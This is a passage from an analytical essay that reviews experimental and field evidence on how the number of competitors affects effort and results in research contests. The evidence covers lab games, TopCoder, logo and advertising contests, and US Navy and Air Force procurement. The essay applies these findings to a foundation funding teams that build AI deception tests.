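The researchers excluded rounds in which a student made no draws from their estimates of the students' standards. But giving up before starting is the most extreme form of discouragement, and a sponsor considering inviting ten teams would want to know how often it happens.

### Ending the contest with an auction

Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (2002), in *Using Auctions To Reward Tournament Winners*, tested contests in which subjects finished their research and then bid both a quality and a price. The sponsor generally paid the winner less in these auctions than with a fixed prize.

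This doesn't refute Schöttner's prediction that a sponsor may prefer a fixed prize when luck matters a great deal, because that prediction is about luck that teams get just by taking part. When teams pay for each draw, an auction can be cheaper in theory too, as in the earlier example with three teams. A lower payment is a saving only if the winning result is equally good.

Linster and Mullin's *Auctions in Defense Acquisition* (2002) reviews other experiments, in which subjects bid for an item but do no research. Battalio, Kogut and Meyer had each bidder submit one bid for a market of five and another for a market of ten, and 86 per cent bid more in the larger market. Dyer, Kagel and Levin compared markets of three and six bidders, and bids were higher in the larger market in about three-quarters of cases. Bidders also offered more when they didn't know how many rivals they had. If suppliers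 behave like these buyers, they will ask for less when they have more rivals or don't know the number.

In a research contest, however, a team that expects a low price has less reason to do the research. An experiment that starts with the bidding can't measure this effect. Sealed bids can also select the wrong winner. In the experiments that Linster and Mullin review, the bidder who valued the item most lost about 12 per cent of the time.

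### Group size and the distribution of luck

*On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* (List, Van Soest and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction that the distribution of luck determines whether effort rises or falls as contestants join. Ryvkin and Drugov also made this prediction.

They explain the idea with an example in which each contestant has either good or bad luck, and effort can't make up the difference. Effort then matters to a contestant only if she and at least one rival are both lucky, or if nobody is. If each contestant has a 25 per cent chance of good luck, effort matters 62.5 per cent of the time with one rival but only 46 per cent with three. If the chance is 75 per cent, going from one rival to three raises the figure from 62.5 to 74 per cent.

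In the laboratory, 136 students at Tilburg University chose an effort between 0 and 100, and a computer then added a random number between −100 and 100. The student with the highest total in each group won €5 and the others received €2. An effort of e cost 3e²/10,000 euros. Each student played ten rounds in a group of two and ten in a group of four, and half of the sessions started with groups of two. The random number had a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of being positive, depending on the session. The predictions in the table assume that students don't mind risk.

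| Distribution of luck | Predicted, 2 people | Observed, 2 people | Predicted, 4 people | Observed, 4 people | Observed change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly bad | 33.3 | 44.2 | 22.9 | 27.0 | −39% |
| Uniform | 25.0 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 29.4 | −8% |
| Mostly good | 33.3 | 35.5 | 42.9 | 35.1 | −1% |

Only the fall in the first row is statistically significant. If group size made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 800 experiments (p = 0.0013). The small falls in the other rows could easily be due to chance.

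The experiment therefore supports only half of the claim. Effort fell when good luck was rare and stayed about the same when it was common, so the distribution of luck seems to matter for discouragement. But effort didn't rise in the last row, as theory predicted it would. List and colleagues write that it did rise once they controlled for attitudes to risk and changes over time. Their regression doesn't support this, since its estimate for groups of four is about 0.4 points below its estimate for groups of two.

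Risk aversion may explain why effort didn't rise. About 80 per cent of the students were risk-averse, and a risk-averse contestant gains less from winning. With the average attitude to risk that List and colleagues measured, predicted effort rises only from 31.3 to 35.5, which is hard to detect with 24 groups of two and 12 groups of four.

The way the researchers presented luck also seems to have affected the students' effort. With two contestants, only the difference between their random numbers matters, and that difference has the same distribution whether luck is mostly bad or mostly good. The two versions are therefore mathematically the same contest, but average effort was 44.2 in one and 35.5 in the other (p = 0.08). With 35.5 as the baseline instead of 44.2, the fall in the first row would be 24 per cent instead of 39 per cent.

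A sponsor who wants the best result would still have preferred four contestants to two in every row. When luck was mostly bad, effort fell by 17 points with four contestants, but the best of four random numbers is on average 25 points higher than the best of two. So if everyone makes the average effort, the best total rises by about 8 points. It rises by 24 points with uniform luck and by 17 when luck is mostly good.

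### An experiment with anglers

List and colleagues ran a second test at a commercial trout pond in the Netherlands, with 64 anglers in four sessions. Each angler fished in four one-hour contests, alternately against one rival and against seven, and the winner always got €10. The researchers measured effort in casts per minute. Trout swim in schools, and anglers could cast only into the water in front of them, so at any moment a few had good luck and most had bad. When luck is distributed this way, theory predicts less effort in the larger groups.

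In the first hour, anglers with one rival made 0.72 casts a minute and those with seven made 0.60, which is 17 per cent fewer (p < 0.02). Later rounds are harder to interpret because the anglers who had started with one rival cast faster in every round, even when they faced seven rivals and the others faced one. Over all four rounds, anglers averaged 0.61 casts a minute in both group sizes.

List and colleagues suggest that the first contest set people's pace for the later ones, while fatigue slowed everyone down. They estimate that moving from a group of eight to one of two changed an angler's effort by about 10 percentage points relative to the general decline (p = 0.096). If the first contest did set the pace, the first hour is the fairest comparison. But that comparison includes only two sessions for each group size, so the weather or who happened to come could explain part of the difference.

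### Contests that people choose to enter

In these experiments the researchers decided who competed with whom. In *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019) instead let subjects choose between entering a contest and taking a guaranteed payment for staying out. Each entrant's chance of winning equalled their share of total spending. The researchers varied the payment for staying out and whether entrants learned the number of other entrants before deciding how much to spend.

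In theory, disclosing the number of entrants doesn't change average spending. Suppose the prize is 100 and there is one possible rival, who enters half the time. An entrant who knows whether the rival has entered spends nothing when alone and 25 when the rival is there, which averages 12.5. An entrant who doesn't know spends 12.5 every time.

Fewer subjects entered when staying out paid more, but the drop was smaller than predicted. When the payment for staying out was low and many people entered, disclosing the number of entrants had no effect on total spending. When the payment was high and few entered, disclosure increased total spending strongly. This is surprising because a subject who knew that nobody else had entered could win without spending anything. However, those who learned that they had one or two rivals spent far more than predicted, which more than offset the savings of those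 who had none.

A sponsor with a fixed prize and a small field may therefore do well to promise at the start to tell the teams how many are competing. A sponsor who buys by auction may do better to keep the number secret, since bidders in the price auctions competed harder when they didn't know it.

Boosey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Eriksson, Teyssier and Villeval. People who chose a tournament over payment per unit of output were less risk-averse, and they made more effort than people assigned to the tournament. Open entry can therefore attract people who respond well to competition. But a study on the crowdsourcing platform Taskcn found that a strong early entry kept able contestants away and lowered overall quality. A foundation that publishes a good deception test as an example might have the same problem.

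### Spending above the prediction

Boosey and colleagues report that in experiments with groups of fixed size, subjects overwhelmingly spend more than the equilibrium amount. Tilburg's students spent more than this in five of the six cells of the table, by 6 to 33 per cent. Risk aversion can't explain the excess, because it should have made them spend less. It is consistent with the results of the price auctions, where a risk-averse bidder offers more to improve the chance of winning.

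Boosey and colleagues attribute the overspending in their experiment to people's enjoyment of winning for its own sake and to the regret they would feel if they lost after giving up a guaranteed payment to enter. Proportional overspending fell quickly as the number of entrants grew when the payment for staying out was high, but didn't fall when it was low.

When the stakes are this small, a little enjoyment of winning can produce a lot of excess effort. At Tilburg, only one round in ten counted for payment. If a student who doesn't mind risk values winning a round at 10 cents, apart from the money, the predicted effort in the first cell of the table rises from 33 to 44, which is what List and colleagues observed. For a university group competing for $1 million, the enjoyment of winning would have to be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to have the same effect, though a gain in reputation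 might be worth that much.

If real teams overspend, a large field is harder to sustain. In the foundation's contest without entry fees, six teams were the cheapest way to buy 100 draws, but each team's rent was so small that spending 2 per cent more on draws than predicted would wipe it out. The limit is 10 per cent with five teams, 21 per cent with four and 94 per cent with two. If teams overspend by 18 per cent, as the groups of four did when luck was uniform or mostly bad, four teams can still cover their costs but five can't. With four teams, the foundation would then get 118 draws for $1.33 million. This is a lower price per draw than it expected to pay with six, so it might reasonably invite four.

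Overspending is a weaker argument for going down to two teams. The Tilburg students exceeded the predicted spending by more in groups of two than in groups of four, which favours the smaller group. But without entry fees, the foundation needs a 50% larger prize to get the same draws from two teams as from four. To offset this, spending relative to the prediction would have to be 1.5 times as high with two teams as with four. At Tilburg, it was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high.

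### From a number on a screen to a research project

A student who chooses an effort of 50 is certain to deliver 50. Raising effort from 25 to 50 costs 56 cents if the round counts, and takes no longer than typing a different number. A research group, by contrast, has to find people, learn the field and decide what to try, and it may discover after six months that it chose badly. The Tilburg students also saw a chart of how likely each random number was, which no research group has. Fishing is closer to real work, but an hour of it doesn't show whether a team would keep working for a year against nine rivals.

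Some researchers give their subjects creative work instead. In *Experimental evidence on the effects of innovation contests*, Brüggemann and Meub (2017) measure both this work and subjects' willingness to cooperate. Both matter in AI safety, where groups build on each other's published results. A researcher who measured only effort would count a contest as a success if it made every group work harder, even if the groups also shared less, which could slow the field down.

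The laboratory contests also provide little evidence about heavy tails. At Tilburg, luck could add at most 100 points. In New Mexico, the best possible draw was twice the average, so nobody could find a result many times better than everyone else's. The strongest theoretical argument for inviting ten teams instead of two depends on results of that kind.

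## Records of software contests

People who enter contests run by the company TopCoder solve hard programming problems, unlike the students at Tilburg. In TopCoder's records, most entrants did slightly worse in larger groups. The best result in a group fell less, and it may have improved on the least predictable problems. But almost all of these groups had 15 to 20 members, so the records are only indirect evidence on whether to invite two teams or ten.

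### Fifteen programmers or twenty

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder's algorithm contests from 2001 to 2007. In each event, several hundred programmers had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems. TopCoder divided them into "rooms" of at most 20 people and ranked them within each room. Each problem started at a set number of points, often 250, 500 or 1,000, and was worth less the longer a programmer took to solve it. Automated tests then checked each program, and any that failed scored nothing.

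Boudreau and colleagues could compare larger rooms with smaller ones on the same problem, because people in many rooms worked on each one. They count each room's work on a problem as a separate contest, which gives 9,661 contests over 645 problems. Room sizes differed partly because several hundred people rarely divide evenly into groups of 20, and partly because some people registered but didn't turn up. Those people didn't know the problems or their rivals in advance, so they can't have stayed away because of either.

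With each additional competitor, the average score in a room fell by 4.6 points, or about 1.6 per cent. The best score fell by 0.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The best score fell less because the discouragement effect lowers both scores, while the parallel-path effect raises only the best one.

After the programming phase, contestants had 15 minutes to look for faults in each other's programs. The average score before this phase fell by almost the same amount, 4.7 points per competitor. Having more people look for faults therefore explains little of the drop in larger rooms.

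The data are weaker because TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random only from 2004. Before that it tried several methods, including filling rooms in order of skill. When Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the average skill in each room, their first estimate of the fall in the average score shrank from 9.2 points to 5.1. Larger rooms evidently had weaker members, and this difference may still affect the final estimate.

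### Problems with no standard method

TopCoder's designers label each problem with the areas of knowledge it draws on, such as geometry, sorting or graph theory, but contestants don't see the labels. There are 16 areas, and about half of the problems belong to only one. According to TopCoder's managers, single-area problems usually have a standard method, while problems that combine several areas don't. Boudreau and colleagues therefore use the number of areas as their measure of uncertainty.

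In one single-area problem, contestants had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length. The solution used a well-known mathematical series, and 82 per cent of submissions were correct. In another problem, which combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics, they had to calculate the chance that a basketball team would score against defenders. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 submitted a program that passed the tests. One contestant wrote afterwards that almost everybody had solved it differently.

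The table gives the change in points for each additional competitor.

| | All problems | One area of knowledge | Several areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score in the room | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

On single-area problems, the discouragement effect is clearly larger, and going from 15 competitors to 20 lowers the best score by about 27 points. On problems that combine several areas, the parallel-path effect is larger, and the same increase raises the best score by about 11 points.

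The evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the 95 per cent interval for the gain itself, calculated from the published standard errors, is roughly −1.6 to +5.9. The safer conclusion is that extra competitors do less harm when a problem has no standard method, and may do some good.

The basketball problem illustrates how the gain could arise. If each person independently has a 14 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one person in the room succeeds rises from 89 per cent with 15 people to 95 per cent with 20. On the bridge problem, a room of 15 would almost always contain a correct answer, so another person could only supply a faster one. But this also means the number of areas may partly measure how hard a problem is. Boudreau and colleagues found that the favourite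 won 7 per cent less often for each additional area a problem combined, though the result isn't statistically significant.

The published figures also seem inconsistent. The average score in a room is 283 points and the best score averages only 314, yet individual scores have a standard deviation of about 300. If all three figures measured the same thing, that standard deviation could hardly exceed 140. Perhaps the average counts all three problems and the best score only one, since a later study of the same contests reports a similar mean and spread for a contestant's total over three problems. If so, the first row of the table exaggerates the discouragement effect about threefold compared with the second. Comparisons within a row would still hold, so the contrast between the two kinds of problem would too.

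In theory, the first few competitors added to a contest help the sponsor more than later ones. With normally distributed luck, going from 15 competitors to 20 raises the expected best draw by 0.13 standard deviations, and in Giebe's model it cuts each competitor's effort by 24 per cent. Going from two to ten raises the best draw by 0.98 standard deviations and cuts effort by 64 per cent. For the same proportional loss of effort, the sponsor gains about twice as much between two and ten. So if extra competitors help in rooms this crowded, they probably help in smaller contests too. But the loss from extra competitors on single-area problems doesn't imply a loss in smaller contests, where a third or fourth competitor might still have helped.

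### Why the strongest do better

The average score fell, but the change differed between contestants. Lakhani and colleagues followed 2,775 contestants through 755 contests with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007, counting all three problems in a room as one contest. By then TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random. Room sizes were also close to random, because TopCoder opened as few rooms as it could with at most 20 people in each. For example, 240 people filled 12 rooms of 20, but one more person meant 13 rooms of 18 or 19.

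When a room grew from 17 people to 19, the least skilled contestants scored about the same, those in the middle scored less, and the most skilled scored more. Within the middle group, the drop in score grew with skill up to a point and then shrank. Only about 5 per cent of the observations come from contestants skilled enough to score more.

This fits Körpeoğlu and Cho's finding that very able contestants may work harder when more rivals enter. An example with one prize shows why only the most able would. A contestant who is better than 90 per cent of programmers has a 19 per cent chance of being better than all of 16 randomly chosen rivals. Two more rivals reduce this to 15 per cent, so she loses a fifth of her chance of winning and has less reason to try. For a contestant who is better than 99 per cent of programmers, the chance falls only from 85 to 83 per cent, and the need to stay ahead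 of a stronger runner-up can outweigh this small loss.

The model that Lakhani and colleagues use comes from the economists Moldovanu and Sela. Each contestant knows her own ability but not her rivals', the best work wins, and good work costs abler people less. Let F(z) be the share of people whose ability is below z, δ(z) the cost of a unit of quality for someone of ability z, and V the prize. With n contestants, a person of ability a then produces work of quality

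V ∫ (1/δ(z)) dF(z)ⁿ⁻¹,

where the integral runs over all abilities up to a. Since F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all her rivals have less ability than z, each level of ability counts in proportion to the chance that her best rival is at that level.

When the room grows from 17 people to 19, the best rival becomes more likely to have any given level of ability above the 94th percentile and less likely to have any given level below it. (The probability density at the percentile q changes from 16q¹⁵ to 18q¹⁷, which is an increase only if q² is greater than 16/18.) Everyone up to the 94th percentile therefore produces worse work. Above it, the loss shrinks as ability rises, and the most able people produce better work, because the added probability falls on levels of ability where quality takes less effort.

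TopCoder's contests had two cash prizes per room and less formal rewards. Lakhani and colleagues fitted the model to the scores, allowing for up to ten rewarded places. The model explains 33 per cent of the variation in scores, the same as a flexible curve fitted without any theory. This is good support for the model within the range of room sizes they observed.

In an earlier draft, Lakhani and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why sponsors who want the single best result often run large open contests. That explanation holds only if the field contains a few people far ahead of the rest. A foundation choosing among ten groups of similar strength can't count on the number of competitors to make any of them work harder.

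### Simulated rooms, prizes and divisions

Lakhani and colleagues then used the fitted model to simulate contests that TopCoder hadn't run. The table shows the changes in points. The average score in the data was 271.

| Simulated change | Average score | Top score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rooms of 25 instead of 14, same prizes per room | −41 | +386 |
| Rooms of 25 instead of 14, prizes raised in proportion | +113 | +1,096 |
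| Prize money moved to the stronger of two divisions: effect on the stronger | +121 | +1,226 |
| Prize money moved to the stronger of two divisions: effect on the weaker | −73 | −330 |

In the first row, TopCoder divides the same competitors among fewer rooms, so it awards fewer prizes and saves 44 per cent of the prize money. Lakhani and colleagues give the saving as 56 per cent, but that is the share TopCoder would still spend. In the second row, TopCoder puts the savings into larger prizes, and the average score also rises.

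Much of the discouragement in larger rooms therefore comes from having less prize money per person, which is consistent with Fullerton and McAfee's model. In the model, if ten teams compete for $1 million and a draw costs $10,000, each team makes nine draws. If the sponsor splits them into two five-team contests, each with a $500,000 prize, each team makes eight. Splitting a large field into small contests doesn't keep effort from falling unless the sponsor also spends more.

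The gains in the top score deserve much less trust. In the older and larger set of records, the best score in a room didn't rise with the number of competitors. Extending the estimate from those records from 14 people to 25 gives a fall of about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 33 either way, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 386. Even if the older figure covers only one problem in three, that wouldn't come close to explaining the gap.

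The likely explanation is that the simulated top score belongs to the most skilled contestant possible, and few rooms have anyone that skilled. The average skill rating was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model assumes that the cost of quality is proportional to (1 − a)², where a is the skill rating, so a unit of quality costs a contestant rated 0.99 about one six-thousandth of what it costs the average contestant. At that rating, small changes in incentives produce very large changes in the predicted score. The simulation also goes beyond the data, in which every room had 15 to 20 people.

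The last two rows concern divisions by skill. TopCoder already separated stronger programmers from weaker ones, and the records come from the stronger division. Lakhani and colleagues simulated dividing this group again. People near the top of each new division do better because they have a better chance of winning, while those near the bottom do worse because no weaker programmers compete with them. Going from one division to four raises the scores of the best people by 268 points in the lowest division and by about 1,500 in the highest.

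The table compares splitting the prize money equally between two equal divisions with giving the stronger division seven times as much as the weaker. Lakhani and colleagues calculate that TopCoder would have to increase its prizes by more than 66 per cent to raise the stronger division's top score as much as this change does. The size of that gain is as doubtful as the other top scores, but shifting money to the stronger division makes sense for a sponsor who will use only the best result. A sponsor who also wants to train newcomers would lose something, since scores in the weaker division fall.

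### What the programmers were competing for

Room size probably caused the changes in TopCoder's scores, because assignment was random. But these contests differ from research contests, and rewards are one of the main differences.

Only about a third of the algorithm contests offered cash, and the average winner in Lakhani and colleagues' sample received $110. Programmers also competed for a public skill rating, which employers such as Google and Microsoft used in hiring. Additional competitors can discourage people even when there is no cash prize. In the contests without one, Boudreau and colleagues found that the average score fell by 5.7 points for each additional competitor, slightly more than in the whole sample.

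But the rating depended on how a programmer did against everyone who worked on the same problems, in every room, so an extra person in her own room hardly affected it. Places below first also seem to have been valuable. In Lakhani and colleagues' estimates, finishing first instead of second accounts for only 17 per cent of the value of winning, and finishing tenth instead of eleventh for 37 per cent. Teams that compete for a single prize have more to lose from an extra rival, so discouragement may well be stronger in a research contest. Academic groups that can publish their results whether they win or lose are more like TopCoder's programmers.

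The programmers also had little control over how much they put into the contest, because they had already set aside the 75 minutes and could only decide how hard to concentrate. A research group that thinks its chances are poor can assign one student to the project instead of five, or not start at all.

TopCoder's staff wrote the tests and solved the problems themselves before each contest, so they knew what a correct answer looked like. Nobody could win by impressing a judge with a poor program, as a team might with a poor deception test. Even a brilliant solution to a 500-point problem earned at most 500 points (apart from a few points for finding faults in rivals' programs), so TopCoder's scores can't have the heavy tail that would most strongly favour inviting ten teams.

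### More people with fewer ideas each

Advertising contests are more like research contests in that people have to judge the entries. Kireyev (2019), in *Markets for Ideas*, studied 181 contests in which brands asked the public for ideas for advertisements. Each person could submit up to five ideas of at most 140 characters each. The average contest attracted 193 entrants and 572 ideas. A jury rated the ideas without knowing who had written them, and the sponsor chose the winners.

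These data also include people who looked at a contest more than once and then didn't enter. Kireyev could therefore estimate how the rules affect the number of entrants, which TopCoder's records don't allow. He used a model of people's decisions to simulate a limit of four ideas per person.

The stricter limit makes room for weaker contestants, and the number of entrants rises by 0.4 to 4.3 per cent. But people who would have submitted five ideas now submit fewer, so the total number of ideas falls by 7 to 11 per cent, and their total quality falls by about as much. A sponsor who increases the number of competitors in this way therefore loses ideas, mainly from the strongest people.

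That loss would matter to a funder collecting labelled examples of deception, but a funder who wants one excellent result would lose less. In Kireyev's model, the quality of the best idea depends roughly on the logarithm of total quality, so the limit lowers the best idea's quality by only about a tenth of the gap between an idea the jury rates 5 and one it rates 4.

Kireyev also simulated different ways of dividing the prize money. With about 200 entrants, it makes almost no difference whether the sponsor offers one prize or twice the usual number. Offering 150 equal prizes, with at most one per person, raises the number of entrants by 1 to 6 per cent and total quality by about as much. These are predictions from a model, since the platform always allowed five ideas per person and never offered more than 50 prizes. They also concern ideas that at first cost their authors a dollar or two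 of effort. A limit on entries would work differently for research groups, which may need months for one attempt.

### One serious rival

The number of entrants can be a poor measure of competition. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) studied online contests in which companies paid a few hundred dollars for the best logo. The average contest had about 35 designers and 100 designs. Companies could rate each design from one to five stars during the contest, so designers learned how good their own work was and how strong the competition was.

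The ratings predicted the winner well. One five-star design had the same effect on a designer's chance of winning as ten four-star designs or nearly 2,000 one-star designs. A designer with one five-star design would therefore have about a 98 per cent chance of winning against 34 rivals with a single one-star design each, but a 50 per cent chance against one rival who also had a five-star design.

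Gross used image-comparison software to measure how much each new design differed from the designer's earlier ones. To separate the effect of ratings from other influences, he compared how designers' choices related to ratings they had already seen and to ratings the company hadn't yet given. Designers who received their first five-star rating and had no strong competition usually submitted a near copy of that design next. Strong competition reduced this tendency by half or more, but when competition was very heavy, designers stopped submitting. They were most likely to try something original when they faced exactly one rival of similar quality.

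A team that keeps refining its first design contributes much less to the parallel-path effect than one that tries something different. Gross asked professional designers to rate the five-star designs again on a finer scale. They rated the novel designs higher on average but also disagreed about them more. A novel design is therefore riskier but better on average, which should suit a sponsor looking for one excellent result.

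Gross's finding is about the number of serious competitors left in contests with about 35 entrants, so it doesn't necessarily support the old advice to invite two teams. A sponsor who doesn't know in advance which teams will be good could invite ten and still end up with two close rivals.

Such a sponsor also has to decide whether to publish scores during the contest. Two close teams that see the scores both have a reason to try something new, but if one team is far ahead, it can see that polishing is enough, and the others can see that they may as well stop. A foundation running a contest for deception tests might therefore do better to keep early scores private until it knows how close the leading teams are.

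## Evidence from government research procurement

Firms that compete for US Navy research contracts can spend more than two years on one problem, as a team building a deception test might, whereas TopCoder's programmers had 75 minutes for three. The Navy usually starts with two or three firms and advances one. Estimates from its contracts suggest that society would gain if more firms continued, mainly because each firm is so likely to fail, but that the Defense Department would lose money.

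### How the Navy narrows the field

Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, studied the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Under this programme, US federal agencies with large research budgets must award about 3 per cent of the money to small firms. Bhattacharya concentrated on the Navy because it usually asks for things it wants to buy, such as a compact power system for an amphibious vehicle. Its contests have up to three phases:

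- In Phase I, the Navy pays each firm it invites about $80,000 to find out, over roughly six months, whether its idea could work.
- In Phase II, it pays the most promising firms to build and test prototypes for about two years. These contracts range from about $200,000 to $2 million.
- In Phase III, it almost always buys the product from one firm or from none. A delivery contract can exceed $25 million.

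The table gives the share of contests between 2000 and 2012 that had each number of firms. It comes from an earlier draft of the paper, Bhattacharya (2018).

| Firms | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I | – | 12.9% | 41.8% | 32.8% | 8.9% | 3.6% |
| Phase II | 16.9% | 61.1% | 19.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Phase III | 91.3% | 8.8% | – | – | – | – |

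The Navy has enough applicants to run larger contests. It receives a median of seven offers for a Phase I contest, according to Bhattacharya's 2021 supplement to the published paper.

### Working backwards from the contracts

In the draft, a simple comparison of contests finds that each extra firm in Phase II is associated with a rise of 7.6 percentage points in the chance of a delivery contract (the average chance is 10.5 per cent). The extra firm may not cause this rise, because more firms reach Phase II when the problem is easier, and the Navy seems to invite more firms when it values the product more.

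Bhattacharya therefore uses a structural model. He writes down how firms and the Navy make their decisions, then looks for the values, costs and rewards that best explain the contracts they signed. In the model, the winning firm receives

c + η(v − c − s),

where v is the product's value to the Navy, c is the firm's cost of delivering it, and s is the surplus (value minus delivery cost) that the next-best firm could offer. If no other firm has succeeded, s is zero. The share η is the part of its extra surplus that the winner keeps.

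The records show only the payment, so Bhattacharya has to infer the rest, starting with the project's value. A firm with a more valuable project has more reason to spend on research, so he treats a larger Phase II contract as a sign of a more valuable project. Because the Navy never pays more than a product is worth to it, the highest delivery payment among projects with the same Phase II spending reveals their value.

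Suppose that value is $15 million, the winner has no successful rival, and the winner keeps half the surplus. If the Navy pays the winner $12 million, the winner's delivery cost must be $9 million, because the payment covers that cost plus half of the remaining $6 million.

The estimate of the firm's share of the surplus comes from its research spending. A firm keeps spending until its last dollar of research earns it one more dollar. If that last dollar adds two dollars of surplus, the firm must be keeping half. This assumes that the Navy's Phase II contract equals what the firm would have chosen to spend, which is hard to check.

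The estimates are sensitive to details of the method. Between the draft and the published paper, the firms' estimated share fell from 63 per cent to about half, and the estimated surplus from a contest with a single firm rose from $15,000 to $250,000. In both versions, the estimates imply that more competition would help society and hurt the Defense Department, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

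### Why extra firms discourage each other so little

Luck matters much more in Phase II than in Phase I. In the draft's estimates, competing firms' projects are nearly equal in value, with a standard deviation of about 3 per cent. But delivery costs vary so much that only about 7 per cent of Phase II attempts lead to a product worth more than it costs to deliver.

Effort has a small influence by comparison. On the same estimates, a firm that doubled its Phase II research would raise its chance of success from 6.7 to about 7.5 per cent, whereas adding a second firm would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 13 per cent.

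The next table shows the simulated change in social surplus relative to a contest with one firm in each phase. Social surplus is the product's value minus the cost of delivery and all research, regardless of how it is divided. The figures are sums of the separate effects given in the published supplement for the kind of project to which the Navy invites four firms.

| Firms in Phase I | One may enter Phase II | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
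| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +33% | +95% | – | – |
| 3 | +52% | +153% | +184% | – |
| 4 | +65% | +191% | +251% | +265% |

Inviting more firms to Phase I helps much less if only one can continue. With four firms at the start, admitting up to four to Phase II instead of two raises surplus by 25 per cent. Microeconomic Insights, which publishes summaries of economic research, gives this figure for more competition in the later phases.

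The supplement also separates the parallel-path effect from the effect of firms changing their effort. Going from one firm to four in both phases raises surplus by 283 per cent if effort stays the same. The change in effort reduces that gain by only 18 percentage points.

Adding a rival discourages Navy contractors only weakly because the Navy doesn't have to buy anything. In a fixed-prize tournament somebody always wins, so adding a second, equal team halves the first team's chance of winning. A Navy contractor loses its reward to a rival only if the rival succeeds. A rival that succeeds 10 per cent of the time can therefore reduce the contractor's expected earnings by at most a tenth.

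The gain from extra firms requires only that most attempts fail and that firms fail independently, which the model assumes. It doesn't require a heavy tail, whereas Ozdenoren and Erkurt's argument for inviting more teams does.

This suggests that a foundation could pay a large prize only for a deception test that meets a high standard. Ten teams might then compete without discouraging each other much, but they would have to trust the foundation to admit that a test had met the standard.

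### What the sponsor wants and what society wants

The Defense Department pays for all the research but keeps only about half of the surplus. In the draft, admitting all four firms to Phase II instead of two raises social surplus by $176,000 per contest but increases the department's loss by $55,000. According to Microeconomic Insights, the published model implies that a department that cared only about its own returns would cut competition to about half its current level and leave firms 34 per cent of the surplus.

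A foundation has less reason to think this way, because it presumably cares about the harm a safety test prevents even when the benefit goes to others. But its budget is limited, so it has to ask what else the money for an extra team could buy.

The best design in the model almost doubles social surplus. Firms would keep all the surplus they add but would pay the Navy fees to take part, which again raises the problem of charging small organisations to enter. If firms kept the whole surplus and paid no fees, contests with two to four firms would lose 45 to 85 per cent of their social surplus, because firms would spend far too much in Phase I. They would overspend because part of the spending only helps a firm take a rival's place, and because firms in Phase I ignore later research costs that the Navy will pay. A modest increase in the firms' share, to 61 per cent, raises surplus by 11 per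 cent.

Making firms share their Phase I breakthroughs raises it by 47 per cent, more than admitting extra firms does. The Navy would give the best plan to every firm in Phase II, including some whose own ideas had failed, so more firms could work on delivering it. A foundation could similarly require teams to publish their early results. It might also have to reward the team that found the best idea, or each team would have a reason to wait for the others.

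### Broad topics and many winners

The Navy tells firms what it wants, but in 2018 the US Air Force began to let firms suggest their own technologies in some competitions, which it called Open. It continued to run Conventional competitions on narrow topics. One Conventional topic, quoted in *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, was "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials."

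Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the effects of winning the two kinds of award. They used a regression discontinuity design within each competition, comparing firms that only just won with firms that only just lost. A simple comparison of all winners and losers could exaggerate the benefit of winning, because winners may be better firms to begin with. Firms close to the cutoff should be about equally good, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award.

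Open awards made firms more likely to win defence contracts outside the small-business programme and increased their venture capital funding and patenting. Conventional awards had none of these effects, but made firms more likely to win further awards from the small-business programme, apparently because some firms became good at winning them.

Open competitions attracted different firms, which could explain part of the contrast. According to a 2021 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Open winners were on average almost ten years younger than other applicants, about half the size and less likely to have worked with the Defense Department. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself matters too. In a 2021 version of the study, for example, winning a Conventional competition also helped innovation when the topic was less specific.

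This evidence doesn't show how many winners a sponsor should choose. A sponsor can broaden a topic, which changes the ideas teams may propose, without changing how many proposals it funds. A foundation could invite any idea for making AI models more honest and fund a single proposal, or it could specify one kind of deception test and fund ten teams to build it.

Ten teams that build the same kind of test are competing for one purchase. When teams have unrelated ideas, they may all succeed, so each has less reason to be discouraged by the others, but the foundation has to compare proposals that have little in common.

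The Air Force awarded more than 2,200 Open contracts in two years, and even the firms that narrowly won one benefited. This suggests that the next few firms in the ranking would have benefited too, but it doesn't show whether the Air Force would have gained as much as it spent on them.

### Six vaccines at once

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed to get a Covid-19 vaccine as quickly as possible. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, and Matthew Hepburn described its strategy in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year. They planned to support two vaccines on each of four technologies, so that a problem with one technology wouldn't stop the whole programme.

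The programme eventually supported six vaccines based on three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus as a carrier, and Novavax and Sanofi-GSK used proteins. By the end of August 2020, the US health department had announced agreements with these companies worth about $11 billion in total. Much of the money paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

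US regulators authorised both messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020, Janssen's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. They never authorised the other two. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

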